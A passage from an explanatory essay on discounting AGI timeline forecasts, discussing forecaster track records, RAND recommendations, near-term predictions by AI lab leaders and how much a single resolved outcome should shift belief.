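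Todd's finding gives a rough size for the smaller discount. If AI capabilities tend to take one to three times as long as executives forecast, Hassabis's two to three years become two to nine, so AGI by his definition would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. But Todd's rule comes from forecasts a few months ahead, and nobody has tested it on forecasts of several years. The factor might be smaller for longer forecasts, because a few months of ordinary delay matter less, or larger, because the later steps may need ideas that nobody has had yet.

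Forecasts about AI research itself are the hardest to discount correctly. The research happens mostly on computers, which suggests a small discount. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have to manage vague goals and that it takes a long time to find out whether a new algorithm really improves a model. In a pilot study it describes, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that progress in the next few years would squeeze the equivalent of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Superforecasters gave 8%. The estimates rose to 18% when people were told to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If research does speed up that much, a discount based on cars and fusion will be far too large for everything that AI can then do without a factory.

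### No forecast of general AI has come due

No AGI forecast has been scored against an outcome, and the RAND researchers list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The weight given to these forecasts therefore has to rest on how forecasters did on other kinds of question. Accuracy about robotaxis may be a poor guide to accuracy about machine intelligence, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-range risk. People also still disagree about whether AI belongs with computing trends or with hyped technologies, and a new test score won't settle the disagreement.

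The first useful tests of these forecasts will come soon. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything by early 2028 at the latest, according to Kanchwala. Legg's date is the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who grade their own scenario of very fast progress, calculated that at 65% of its pace the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. However, they expect slower growth in computing power to delay it.

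A single outcome can shift the weights only by a limited amount. Suppose one forecaster gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, the odds that the bolder forecaster has the better model should rise by a factor of 6.5. If it doesn't, they should fall by a factor of 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6. Either update would be useful, but neither would settle an argument between people who started far apart. Both updates also assume that the forecasters agree on whether the event happened, and they could easily disagree about whether an AI can do "the cognitive tasks that most people typically do".

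The RAND researchers recommend that governments treat AGI forecasts as they treat military scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because the consequences would be so large. The researchers also suggest agreeing in advance on signs that should make people who expect AGI late revise their dates, such as AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks unaided or do more than half of AI research. Forecasts of those signs could be scored years before forecasts of AGI.
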